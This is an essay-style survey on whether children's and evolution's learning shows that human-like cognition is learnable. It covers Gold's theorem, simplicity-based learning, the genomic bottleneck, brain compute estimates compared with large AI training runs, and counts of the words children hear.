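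The rules give different results only in longer sentences, such as "The child who is sleeping is hungry". Moving the first "is" gives "Is the child who sleeping is hungry?", which no English speaker would say. Moving the main clause's "is" gives "Is the child who is sleeping hungry?" A child who heard only short questions could not tell which rule adults follow, and might well prefer the wrong one, since it requires no knowledge of clauses.

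*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general argument in five steps. A learner has to find the correct rule among many candidates. The language it hears is finite and noisy, and doesn't rule out most of the wrong rules. Children reliably arrive at the correct rule anyway. It isn't obvious how a general-purpose learning method could do this. The conclusion is that children must have biases specific to language that guide them.

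The claim about children's success has good support. In a 1987 experiment, children aged four years and seven months or older consistently used the main-clause rule. The claim about their input is less secure. By a 2002 estimate, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the sentences adults address to children distinguish the two rules, and Yang and colleagues found 0.22 per cent in a broader collection that includes film subtitles and stories. But even at 0.1 per cent, a child who hears a million sentences will hear a thousand that distinguish the rules. Other constructions may also reveal that sentences are built from clauses. However, after training on text like what children hear, transformers, the networks behind today's language models, score only 52 to 56 per cent on such questions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

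The last step is the most doubtful, because a bias need not be specific to language. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, notes that every learning method must restrict the functions it can learn. Empiricists, who think that general learning mechanisms are enough for language, therefore also need a prior. The existence argument depends less on whether this prior is specific to language than on how much it contains and how hard it was to find.

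### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a theorem that seemed to give the nativist argument a mathematical basis. As Clark and Lappin (2013) describe it in *Complexity in Language Acquisition*, a learner hears one grammatical sentence after another, and nobody corrects its mistakes. Every sentence of the language eventually appears. After each sentence the learner names a grammar, and it succeeds if it eventually names a correct one and keeps it from then on. It must do this for every language in a given class, whatever order the sentences arrive in.

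Gold proved that no learner can succeed on a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. His result covers all the classes in the Chomsky hierarchy, the standard ranking of grammars by their power.

To see why, suppose the only word is "a", so the possible sentences are "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on. An adversary repeats "a" until the learner guesses the language that contains only "a". The learner must eventually guess this, or it would fail on that language. The adversary then adds "aa" and repeats the two sentences until the learner guesses the language that contains just those two. Then it adds "aaa", and so on forever. Every string of a's eventually appears, so the learner is hearing the infinite language that contains them all, but it changes its guess infinitely often.

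Many linguists concluded that children can consider only a narrow range of grammars. But *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) points out that such theorems often depend on unnatural samples of language, designed to defeat any learner, and parents don't choose their sentences to mislead their children. If people used "aa" in one sentence out of ten, the chance of hearing 200 independent sentences without it would be less than one in a billion. A learner that hadn't heard it by then could safely treat it as ungrammatical. Clark and Lappin conclude that grammatical examples alone provide enough information, as long as they arrive at random from a distribution that isn't pathological. They add that Gold's model is also unrealistic in a way that helps the learner, because it allows unlimited time.

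Clark and Lappin's second objection would apply even if Gold's assumptions were correct. A learner may be able to consider far more languages than it can reliably learn. Suppose a learner only memorises the sentences it hears, and it hears 1,000. It can't learn a language of a million sentences because it hears too few examples, but nothing in its design excludes such a language. So a limit on what children can learn doesn't imply that they are born with a list of permitted grammars.

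### Choosing the simplest grammar

Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi gave a much more general answer to Gold in 2007. Their learner prefers the grammar that allows the shortest description of everything it has heard, counting the length of the grammar itself. Hsu and colleagues illustrate this with a restriction on contractions. English speakers say "He's taller than she is" but not "He is taller than she's". A child who assumed that "is" can always contract would never hear a sentence that contradicted it.

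But the assumption makes the description longer. In an efficient code, recording an event of probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. If a permissive grammar gives the full form and the contraction equal chances, it takes one bit to record which one a speaker used. A grammar that forbids the contraction in that position needs no bits there, since only one form is possible. Suppose stating the restriction takes 100 extra bits. After the child has heard 100 such sentences, the stricter grammar has saved as many bits as the restriction added.

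The ideal learner applies this principle to every possible computer program. It treats each program as a possible source of the language and gives shorter programs more weight, with each additional bit halving the weight. It then predicts the next symbol of the text, which arrives as a string of 0s and 1s. Let sₙ be the expected squared difference between its probability for the nth symbol and the true one. Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

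s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the true probabilities. If K is 1,000, the errors over an infinitely long text add up to no more than about 347, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. Chater and Vitányi derived a similar limit for grammar. The total probability that the learner gives to ungrammatical next words has an expected value of at most K/ln 2, or about 1,443 in this example. These results hold for any text that a computable random process could produce, even if its sentences depend on one another.

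No computer can run this learner, because weighing all the programs exactly requires knowing which of them ever produce the text it has heard, and no general method can determine that. Hsu and colleagues say it is an open question how closely a real learner can approximate the ideal one. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a reply to an empiricist, objects that the result restricts the kinds of text the learner must handle and still doesn't make learning feasible. Chater and Vitányi therefore answer the claim that the data could never be enough, but their theorem doesn't show that the computation can be done in feasible time.

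Learning may also take more data than a child receives. In 2010, Hsu and Chater applied the simplicity test to particular constructions, using collections of adult speech and writing. They estimated that learning a construction would take from a few months to more than a lifetime, depending on the construction. Clark (2015) thinks that critics of nativism have good arguments against the negative results, but that showing learning to be "not impossible" doesn't explain how children do it.

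Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier took a step towards such an explanation in 2011. They argued that a learner using Bayesian probability could infer from child-directed speech that grammar is hierarchical, meaning that sentences consist of phrases within phrases. The main-clause rule for questions depends on this kind of structure. Their learner didn't need to assume in advance that language is hierarchical, but it had to be able to represent hierarchical grammars. Yang and colleagues count this work among early statistical models that, they report, had some apparent success but failed to generalise to other types of sentence.

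### What a smaller set of hypotheses saves

The sample bound from computational learning theory shows what a child would gain by starting with a narrower range of grammars. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate rules, an error of 1 per cent and 99 per cent confidence, about 70,000 labelled examples are enough. Suppose that evolution has narrowed the candidates to 2¹⁰⁰, with the correct one still among them. The bound becomes

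m ≥ 100 × (ln 2¹⁰⁰ + ln 100) = 100 × (69.3 + 4.6) ≈ 7,400.

The inherited prior has removed about nine-tenths of the examples. It has also removed nearly all the candidates, but those that remain are still far too many to try one by one:

| Candidate rules | Sufficient examples | Time to try every rule at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 70,000 | more than 10²⁸⁴ years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | about 7,400 | about 40 trillion years |
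| 2³⁰ | about 2,500 | about a second |

Chomsky's theory of Principles and Parameters, introduced in 1981, holds that all human languages share the same basic grammar and that children only have to set a small number of switches, such as whether verbs come before or after their objects. With n switches there are 2ⁿ possible grammars. Since any finite collection of languages is learnable in Gold's sense, many linguists thought the theory made the learning problem trivial.

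Clark and Lappin disagree. They point out that theorists prove learning to be hard by constructing this kind of collection, a finite set of 2ⁿ grammars with n switches, in which finding the right settings would mean solving a cryptographic problem. Finding them can be this hard because the effect of one switch may depend on all the others, in which case the learner can't set them one at a time.

Their argument has less force if there are few switches, since a computer can easily test every combination of thirty. But the argument does show that counting grammars isn't enough to establish that a child could find the right one. A smaller set is sometimes harder to search, as in Hirahara's parity problem, which becomes NP-hard only when the learner must find a short program.

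The way a learner represents grammars also matters. A finite-state automaton is a machine that reads a sentence one word at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. In a deterministic automaton, each word leads to exactly one next state, while in a nondeterministic one it may lead to several. Both kinds can describe the same languages. An efficient method exists for learning deterministic automata if the learner can ask a suitable teacher whether a sentence is grammatical. Cryptographic assumptions imply that no efficient method exists for nondeterministic automata, even with such a teacher. If the learner only hears sentences, learning is hard even with deterministic automata.

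Clark and Lappin think learning is easier when the parts of a grammar correspond to patterns that a learner can observe. For example, a learner might put two phrases in the same category if each can replace the other in any sentence. Researchers have found efficient methods for learning some grammars of this kind. Real words can rarely replace each other in every sentence, and later methods allow categories to overlap. If this approach is right, evolution could have given children a good way to represent sentences without giving them a list of possible grammars. Clark and Lappin themselves think children learn mainly from data.

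A prior can reduce computation, but only some priors reduce it enough to matter. Noisy parity on 1,000 bits is infeasible in general, as far as anyone knows. If the learner knows in advance that the secret subset has at most three positions, only about 167 million subsets remain, and a computer can check them all. Knowing only that the subset has an even number of positions would barely help, even though it eliminates half the candidates.

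### What newborns have and what a genome can hold

Observations of young animals give more direct evidence of inherited structure than arguments about grammar do. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke thinks infants start with a few systems for understanding objects, agents, number and space, which she calls core knowledge. Face perception may also be partly inborn. Zador reports that human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth. They might have learned this very quickly, but monkeys raised without seeing any faces still preferred faces when they first saw them.

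Zador, a neuroscientist, argues that animals owe most of their behaviour to their genomes. Spiders hunt as soon as they are born, and colts walk within hours. Different species of deer mice dig differently shaped burrows, and a mouse fostered by another species still digs like its biological parents. Zador acknowledges that people may spend more time learning than any other animal, but he thinks human learning also builds on inherited foundations. For example, a child has to learn which face is its mother's, but it may be born with circuits for processing faces.

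The size of the genome limits how much of this structure evolution can pass on. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four possibilities, so it carries at most two bits, and the whole genome carries at most about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The useful amount may be much smaller, since not all DNA has a function. If only a tenth of it did, the limit would be 75 megabytes.

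The human brain has far too many connections for the genome to list. Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. It takes about 37 bits to identify one neuron among 10¹¹, so a full list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times as many as the genome can hold. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. It doesn't arise in simple animals such as the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and a genome with ample room for a complete wiring diagram.

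Although the bottleneck rules out a brain whose every connection is innate, the genome could still encode a strong prior, because a short rule can determine a large structure. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. A rule can also specify how a network learns. Zador gives the example of a one-sentence instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, which specifies an extremely capable network. The instruction is short because it omits how to find the network, and finding it may take an enormous amount of computation. A genome could use growth rules to lay down useful circuits and learning rules to adjust them.

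### Compressing a network into a small genome

Simple growth rules usually produce repetitive structures, and it isn't obvious that they could produce a network that does something as specific as recognising handwriting. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested this with artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They used one network with 636,010 adjustable numbers to recognise handwritten digits, and a much smaller network to serve as its genome.

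Every neuron in the large network has a ten-bit label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and calculates the strength of the connection between them, so it can generate the large network one connection at a time. The researchers trained the large network briefly, adjusted the small one to approximate the resulting connections, and then used the small one to build a new large network. They repeated this cycle 500 times.

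A small network with 1,973 numbers could generate a network with 322 times as many, which correctly recognised 94 per cent of new digits without further training. Ordinary training reached about 98 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, a network generated from a genome 92 times smaller scored 76 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for the fully trained network and 10 per cent for guessing. A generated network still played the video game BeamRider very well when its genome was about 3,500 times smaller than the network itself.

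These experiments show that a short description can contain a specific ability, at least for narrow tasks. They give less support to the idea that such a description speeds up learning. On the photographs, the generated networks performed better at first but then improved at the same rate as networks that began with random connections. The digit-recognising network learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than a random one. But when the researchers transferred only the first layer of the photograph network to a network learning to read house numbers, the network with the compressed version reached 50 per cent accuracy in about 3.2 rounds of training, while one with a direct copy took 4.8. The first layers seem to contain features useful for many kinds of image.

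The method also differs from evolution because, after each cycle, the researchers wrote what the large network had learned back into its genome. In animals, a mother's experience does not rewrite the DNA she passes on. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this step is biologically unrealistic, though they think its overall effect resembles natural selection. Their results therefore show that good short genomes exist for these tasks, but not how long a blind search would take to find one.

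### About 1.5 megabytes of language

If the genome has room for only part of an adult's knowledge, experience must supply the rest. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, made a rough estimate of how much an English speaker learns about the language by the age of 18. For each kind of knowledge, they compared a learner's uncertainty before and after learning:

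| Kind of knowledge | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 | 375–1,500 |
| Forms of words | 400,000 | 200,000–640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 12,000,000 | 553,809–40,000,000 |
| Frequencies of words | 80,000 | 40,000–120,000 |
| Syntax | 697 | 134–1,394 |
| Total | about 12.5 million | about 0.8–41 million |

The figure for meanings assumes that a speaker knows 40,000 words and idioms, and that each meaning has a position in a 300-dimensional space, with one bit per dimension. For syntax, Mollica and Piantadosi took 111 textbook sentences and counted the ways to divide each one into nested pairs of phrases. A three-word sentence has two possible structures, so specifying the right one takes one bit. An eleven-word sentence has 16,796 possible structures, so specifying the right one takes about 14 bits.

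The total is about 0.2 per cent of the genome's maximum capacity, so the genome has room for this much information. But words make up almost all of the total, and children can't inherit the words of a particular language, since any child can learn any language. Even if children are born with all the concepts that words express, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed, they still have to learn which word goes with which concept. Matching 40,000 words to 40,000 concepts takes 553,809 bits, which is the source of the lower estimate for meanings.

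Nativists have concentrated on syntax, but Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that children have only 697 bits of it to learn, or about one bit every two or three days over five years. The two researchers suggest that any inherited knowledge specific to language is more likely to help with the meanings of words. However, they assume that sentences consist of phrases within phrases, and count only the information a learner needs to pick the right arrangement. They leave out the information needed to discover this hierarchical structure, which nativists claim children could not have worked out from what they hear.

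A small number of bits can also leave many possibilities to search. Mollica and Piantadosi note that 697 bits distinguish about 10²¹⁰ possible systems. Children must have some way of finding the right one without trying them all, whether they inherited it as knowledge of grammar or as a general ability to learn.

Someone building a learner from scratch would need an equivalent of that inheritance, but might not have to repeat evolution's search to get it. Zador points out that engineers based convolutional networks, which look for the same features in every part of an image, partly on the structure of the visual cortex. Because this wiring is built in, a network doesn't have to learn separately that a cat on the left of a picture looks like a cat on the right. But engineers could copy it only because neuroscientists had already found it in a brain. Evolution had no finished brain to copy,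 and a limit of six billion bits still leaves 2 to the power of six billion possible genomes.

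## The reply that brains tell us little about machine learning

A sceptic can accept that children learn human cognition in feasible time, and that evolution produced their brains without unusual luck, but still deny that anything follows for artificial intelligence. On this view, human learners show only that brains can learn cognition by living in the world. A network trained on recorded text is a different learner and learns from different material. Learning theory supports the general point, because small changes in what a learner receives can make a large difference, as when noise is added to the labels of a parity problem.

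### How a child differs from a language model

Children inherit likes and dislikes as well as brain structure, and these affect what they learn. An article in the magazine Asterisk describes a theory by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, that divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, starts with little useful content and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by the genome. It sends reward signals that determine the learning subsystem's goals. A reward for having offspring would come far too late to teach an infant anything, so intermediate rewards evolved for things like warmth, play and exploration.

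Songbirds show how elaborate such rewards can be. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the remembered song. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so it performs the song without revising it. A language model gets most of its initial training from a much simpler signal, which measures how well the model predicted the next piece of text.

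The Asterisk article acknowledges that the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated. As evidence for the theory, it cites a 2023 study which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. But engineers can write reward signals too. In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed a computational model of an infant that starts with a detector for one object making another move. The object causing the movement is often a hand, so the model can learn to recognise hands from the detector's output. Since people tend to look towards their hands, the model can then learn to judge where someone is looking. Inherited teaching signals therefore distinguish children from ordinary language models, but not from every possible machine.

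Children also have bodies. In an experiment led by Felix Hill, artificial agents learned some combinations of words and were then tested on new ones. *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, a post by one of the researchers, reports that agents in an interactive three-dimensional world got every new combination right, while agents that learned from still images did much worse. The post adds that controlled experiments have found little evidence that such experience improves language models on language-only tests. So a body can help a learner connect words with things, but nobody has shown that a system needs one to use language well.

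The brain's hardware and learning rules also differ. The brain stores memories in the same tissue that does the computing, whereas a standard computer moves data between separate memory and processing units. The brain also keeps changing as a person thinks, so someone who works on a problem for ten minutes relies in the last five on what they learned in the first five. An ordinary language model can use new information while that information is in its input, but its weights, the strengths of its connections, stay fixed after training.

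The most important difference for the 2024 proof is in the data. The engineer in AI-by-Learning has only records of what people did, whereas a child also acts and sees the results. A toddler who says "juice" when she wants milk gets juice, but conversations between fluent adults contain few such mistakes and so give little information about their consequences. The engineer can redesign the network and its learning rule, but can't observe the results of actions that nobody took.

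van Rooij and colleagues let their engineer use any learning method, so a more brain-like method would not by itself escape their theorem. A machine that could act and observe the results would be solving a different problem. The sceptic therefore has a stronger case against learning from records than against machine learning in general.

### Evolution as training or as design

How much we can learn about machine learning from childhood also depends on what we compare evolution to. One possible comparison is a long training run. Engineers usually train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors, and evolution also improved the brain through many small changes. On this reading, a newborn is like a trained network, and childhood is like fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a network to particular tasks.

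Some people use this comparison to predict a sudden jump in AI capabilities. According to *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, an essay that rejects the prediction, they reason that evolution produced brains that gained abilities far faster than evolution could add them, so gradient descent may produce something inside a network that gains abilities far faster than gradient descent can add them.

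Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, instead compares the genome to the code for a learning algorithm, evolution to the engineers who wrote that code, and learning within a lifetime to training.

| In biology | Evolution as training | Evolution as design |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | A long training run | Engineers writing code |
| A newborn's brain | A trained network | A network before training |
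| Childhood | Fine-tuning | The training run |
| An adult's brain | A fine-tuned network | A trained network |

If evolution counts as training, then childhood is only the last stage of learning, and its speed is little evidence of how long learning takes from scratch. Anyone making the existence argument would then have to rely mainly on its evolutionary version. The fair comparison for a machine's training run would be evolution's total computation, which is far greater than that of one lifetime.

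If evolution counts as designing the learner, the argument from childhood is much stronger. It then shows that some learning algorithm can start with little knowledge and reach adult cognition within decades. An engineer would still have to find such an algorithm, but might do so by understanding the problem instead of repeating evolution's search.

The genomic bottleneck favours the design reading. Fine-tuning starts from all the weights from earlier training, but a newborn can't inherit a full list of its brain's connections. Byrnes infers from this that people learn almost everything they know during their lives. He later accepted that the number of synapses doesn't measure stored knowledge, but he still thinks the conclusion holds under very conservative assumptions.

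Byrnes goes further and claims that animals begin life with instincts but no knowledge. By knowledge he means a web of connected concepts that supports prediction and planning. His claim is hard to reconcile with the core knowledge that Spelke attributes to infants. But the design reading doesn't require that newborns lack knowledge, because code can include useful starting values as well as a learning rule.

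A vision researcher who commented on *What cognitive science can learn from AI* also denies that training a network is a reasonable stand-in for evolution, but concludes that engineers should build in much more innate structure, because networks need so much more data than people do. On this view, evolution shaped the brain extensively, and an engineer can't replace that with a simple learning rule and more text.

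Byrnes expects the design work to be manageable. He argues that automated search suits programs that take little computation to run but are too complicated for people to write, such as programs that recognise trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms are the opposite, because they take a lot of computation to run but rest on a few simple principles. If each candidate needs months or years to learn about the world before anyone can judge it, an automated search has very little feedback to work from. People can learn more from each attempt by inspecting the results and working out what went wrong. Byrnes also points out that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm by then.

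This argument depends on the assumption that the brain's learning algorithm is simple. Byrnes attributes much of the brain's inherited complexity to the steering subsystem, and expects engineers to replace that subsystem with their own reward functions. But if children learn language and social skills because of their inherited rewards, a machine with the same learning algorithm and different rewards might learn something else. That machine could be very capable without becoming human-like, and the existence argument is about becoming human-like.

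### The computation in one lifetime

The design reading raises the question of how much computation a human learner uses. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, measures computing speed in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a form like scientific notation. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several estimation methods. He relies most on estimating how much computation a computer would need to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks.

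Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, given the right software. He finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent. A billion seconds is about 32 years. If 10¹⁵ FLOP per second covers the brain's learning as well as its other activity, the total from birth to that age is

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

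Stopping at age 18 would reduce the estimate of 10²⁴ operations to about 6 × 10²³, a small change compared with the uncertainty about the brain. In 2020, the Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. At that speed, 10²⁴ operations would take 29 days if the machine could speed up the learning process and keep all its processors busy.

The largest known training run far exceeded the central estimate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

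| Brain estimate (FLOP per second) | Total over a billion seconds (FLOP) | Grok 4's training compared with this total |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times as much |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | one two-thousandth as much |

Larger training runs may exist, because developers often don't publish enough information for a direct estimate. When Epoch AI infers computation from benchmark scores, its estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 21 times the central figure for a lifetime.

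If a network still fell short of human cognition after 10²⁶ FLOP of training, that would count against its training method, not against every method. A sceptic might say that machines have now had hundreds of lifetimes' worth of computation, so any such failure shows that machine learning can't produce human-like cognition. But the lifetime figure applies to the brain's own way of learning. A network with a different learning rule and different data might need much more computation, or might be learning the wrong thing.

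A defender of the existence argument can't treat Carlsmith's estimate as proof of success either. It assumes the right software, which he says may be very hard to create, and enough memory and fast enough connections to use all the computing power. It also leaves out whatever resources went into the brain's evolution.

More computation doesn't guarantee more ability, even among similar machines. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was initially trained on more data than any earlier model, but that assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that other companies had better algorithms.

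### Whether a machine could learn as a brain does

Deery (2020), in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, argues that engineers lack what evolution gave the brain, even if they have enough computing power. In Deery's view, a species' survival needs shape its intelligence and are also the proper standard for measuring it. Artificial systems have no evolutionary history, so engineers must either explicitly represent what evolution supplied or replicate it. Deery argues that they can do neither with classical AI, deep learning or a combination of the two, and concludes that nobody can currently build systems that are intelligent in anything like the way animals are.

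The argument does not adequately support this conclusion. Deery says it is unclear how engineers could represent or replicate what evolution supplied, but that doesn't show they can't. The conclusion is also about what people can build now, whereas the existence argument is only that some feasible process can produce a learner of cognition.

A physicalist can reply more generally that evolution explains how the brain got its structure, but the structure determines how the brain learns. A machine with the relevant structure would learn in the same way even if it had no ancestors, so engineers would need to reproduce that structure but not the evolution that produced it. Byrnes makes a similar point about flight. People who wanted to build a machine with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics rather than breeding generations of machines.

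The reply relies on the idea that different physical systems can carry out the same computation. An essay published by the Long Now Foundation calls this platform independence and gives the example of engineers moving a program from one kind of computer to another. Carlsmith grants at the outset that sufficiently powerful computers could in principle perform any cognitive task that a brain can. Byrnes gives the extreme case of a program that runs a snapshot of an adult brain forward in time. It would already have an adult's knowledge and could keep learning, although nobody knows how to make one.

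Two machines can compute the same thing at very different speeds. Byrnes imagines writing two ordinary programs, one that sorts a list and one that analyses a signal, as inputs to a simulated general-purpose machine. Both would still give the right answers, but probably many orders of magnitude more slowly. Such a slowdown can make a brain simulation useless in practice even if the problem still counts as tractable in complexity theory. The claim that some machine can do efficiently whatever a brain does efficiently therefore depends on the machine having the right hardware or simulating the brain with only a modest slowdown, as well as on the brain being physical.

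With that condition, the physicalist reply refutes the claim that only biological brains can learn cognition in feasible time. Some machine could learn it too, if it had the equivalent of a child's inherited brain, body and surroundings. The reply doesn't show how to design such a machine, or that it could learn the same things from recorded behaviour. A sceptic who objects only to learning from records can accept the reply, because children don't learn from records alone.

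## How much language and sensory experience children receive

The childhood version of the existence argument depends on the premise that children learn from little data. Critics of language models rely on the same premise when they contrast a child with a machine trained on a large part of the internet. A child receives a tiny fraction of the words that a language model does, but may receive far more raw data through sight and hearing, so whether the premise is true depends on what one counts.

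### Counting the words in a day

In the 1980s the psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley began visiting 42 American families once a month to record an hour of ordinary life. Their team transcribed the recordings by hand and scaled up the hourly word counts to cover a child's waking hours. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) reports that, by their figures, American children receive about 10 to 33 million words by the age of three.

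Many researchers now use LENA (Language Environment Analysis) instead. The child wears a small recorder in a pocket for a whole day. Software divides the recording into stretches and labels each one as a man, a woman, the child, another child, overlapping speech, electronic media, noise or silence. It then uses a formula to estimate the number of adult words from the consonants and vowels it detects in clear adult speech, without recognising the words themselves.

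The software's adult word count was on average only 2 per cent too low across 70 hours of recordings that people had also transcribed, but its errors on particular stretches of sound were larger. Its sensitivity and precision in identifying adult and child speech ranged from 68 to 82 per cent, mainly because it misclassified some clear speech as overlapping voices or noise. It also can't distinguish an adult talking to the child from an adult talking on the phone.

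*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) estimates that a child hears about 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in four years. The daily figure comes from a 2017 study led by Jill Gilkerson, which recorded 329 English-speaking families around Denver with LENA devices. The families averaged 12,709 adult words in a 12-hour day, and after the first few months the amount did not change with the child's age.

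Even a whole day is a small sample of a childhood. When some of the Denver families recorded on two consecutive days, the correlation between their word counts was 0.66, and for recordings four weeks apart it was 0.44. A family that seems unusually quiet on one day is therefore likely to be closer to average over a year. Among 227 Australian six-month-olds, *How many words are Australian children hearing in the first year* reports a mean of 16,846 adult words a day and a range from 2,958 to 39,583. Extrapolating those extremes to the age of five gives 5 million words for one child and 72 million for another, which probably overstates the difference between them.

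### The thirty-million-word gap

Hart and Risley became famous for projecting that by the age of four, children in poor families would have heard 30 million fewer words than children of professionals. Critics point out that the poorest group contained only six children, that an observer's presence may have made some parents talk more, and that the hour-long visits usually took place in the early evening, when families talk a lot. Multiplying the word counts from those visits by 14 to represent a whole day would inflate both the totals and the gap.

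In the Denver recordings, children of the most educated mothers had heard about 4 million more words by the age of four than children of the least educated. The gap reached 30 million only between the most talkative 2 per cent of families and the quietest 2 per cent. The Australian averages were almost identical for mothers with more and less education. But in day-long recordings from 61 North American homes, Bergelson (2019) found that children of more educated mothers heard more speech addressed to them. These findings can both be true if more educated mothers direct more of their talk to the child while the total talk in the home is similar.

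For the existence argument, the gap matters less than the general level of Hart and Risley's counts, because later estimates still draw on them. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, pools their transcripts with those of a later study of the same question and estimates that children hear 1,537 words an hour addressed to them. The Denver recordings contain only about 1,060 adult words an hour, even though LENA also counts overheard speech. The difference may be partly due to LENA discarding overlapping voices, and the families were different, but short visits that catch parents at their most talkative would also produce such a difference.

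### Children whom adults rarely address

All of these families lived in rich English-speaking countries. For *Everyday language input and production in 1001 children from 6 continents*, Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 40,000 hours of recordings of children under about four in 12 countries, in settings ranging from cities to farming and foraging communities. They counted vocalisations per hour, so their results don't give a total number of words. For every 100 extra adult vocalisations an hour, children produced 27 more of their own, and this association grew stronger with age. The mother's education made no significant difference to how much the children vocalised.

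Part of this correlation may come from children's influence on adults, since a talkative child gives adults more to answer. In *How strong is the relationship between caregiver speech and language development?*, Coffey and Snedeker combine 71 studies with 4,760 participants and caution that differences in study design affect how strong and reliable the association appears.

Differences between cultures can be much larger than those between American families. *Cross linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences* reports that one research group found speech addressed to the child made up almost ten times as large a share of what young children heard in Chicago as in a Yucatec Mayan community in Mexico. Among the Tsimane', who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia, recent estimates of speech addressed to young children are as low as half a minute an hour.

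At 0.4 seconds per word, half a minute of continuous speech an hour is about 75 words. Over 12 waking hours, that comes to 900 words a day, or about 1.6 million over five years, yet Tsimane' children grow up to speak Tsimane'.

Children also overhear other people, and nobody knows how much that helps. Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, estimated Tsimane' children's input under several definitions. When they counted background, overlapping and non-linguistic vocalisations as well as near and clear speech, the estimate quadrupled. A single recording can thus support very different claims about how little language a child needs, depending on whether background conversation counts.

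### From a day to a childhood

Frank puts children's input at between 100,000 and a million words a month. His hourly rate gives a figure in the middle, at 1,537 words × 12 hours × 30.4 days, or about 561,000 words a month. If the rate stays constant, the totals are as follows:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words a month | 100,000 | 561,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Total by age 5 | 6 million | 34 million | 60 million |
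| Total by age 18 | 22 million | 121 million | 216 million |
| How many times larger a trillion words is than the total at 18 | 46,000 | 8,300 | 4,600 |

Other estimates for the first five years fall in the same range. Yang and colleagues list 15 to 55 million words from Hart and Risley's work and 10 to 35 million from the Denver study. *Performance and competence intertwined* (2025) estimates about 10 million utterances, based on Hart and Risley's figure of 487 utterances an hour and the time children are awake at each age. The average utterance in Hart and Risley's data was 3.5 to 4.4 words long, depending on the family's social class, so 10 million utterances would be 35 to 45 million words.

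These estimates aren't independent, since several reuse Hart and Risley's data. They also change considerably with small choices. *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) assumes nine waking hours a day instead of twelve, which would cut the middle case by a quarter, and warns readers to take its own totals "with a large grain of salt". It is also uncertain how much time a fixed body of text represents. *Age-Dependent Analysis and Stochastic Generation of Child-Directed Speech* (2024) equates about 5 million words of American speech to children, from the CHILDES archive, with up to a year of input. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) treats the same words as 14 per cent of a three-year-old's total, or about five months.

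The totals at 18 are even rougher, because nobody has recorded teenagers in the same way and older children also read. *Effects of High-Order Co-occurrences on Word Semantic Similarities* (2008) uses a reading speed of 100 words a minute. At that speed, reading for an hour a day from age 8 to 18 would add about 22 million words, which would double the low case but add only a tenth to the high one. Someone who reads faster and for longer could add over a hundred million.

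Frank reports that developers routinely train even open-source models on trillions of words. A child hearing a million words a month, which is a high rate, would need more than 80,000 years to hear one trillion. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because its training text covers far more subjects than any child learns about, but no plausible revision of the child's total would close a gap of several thousand to one.

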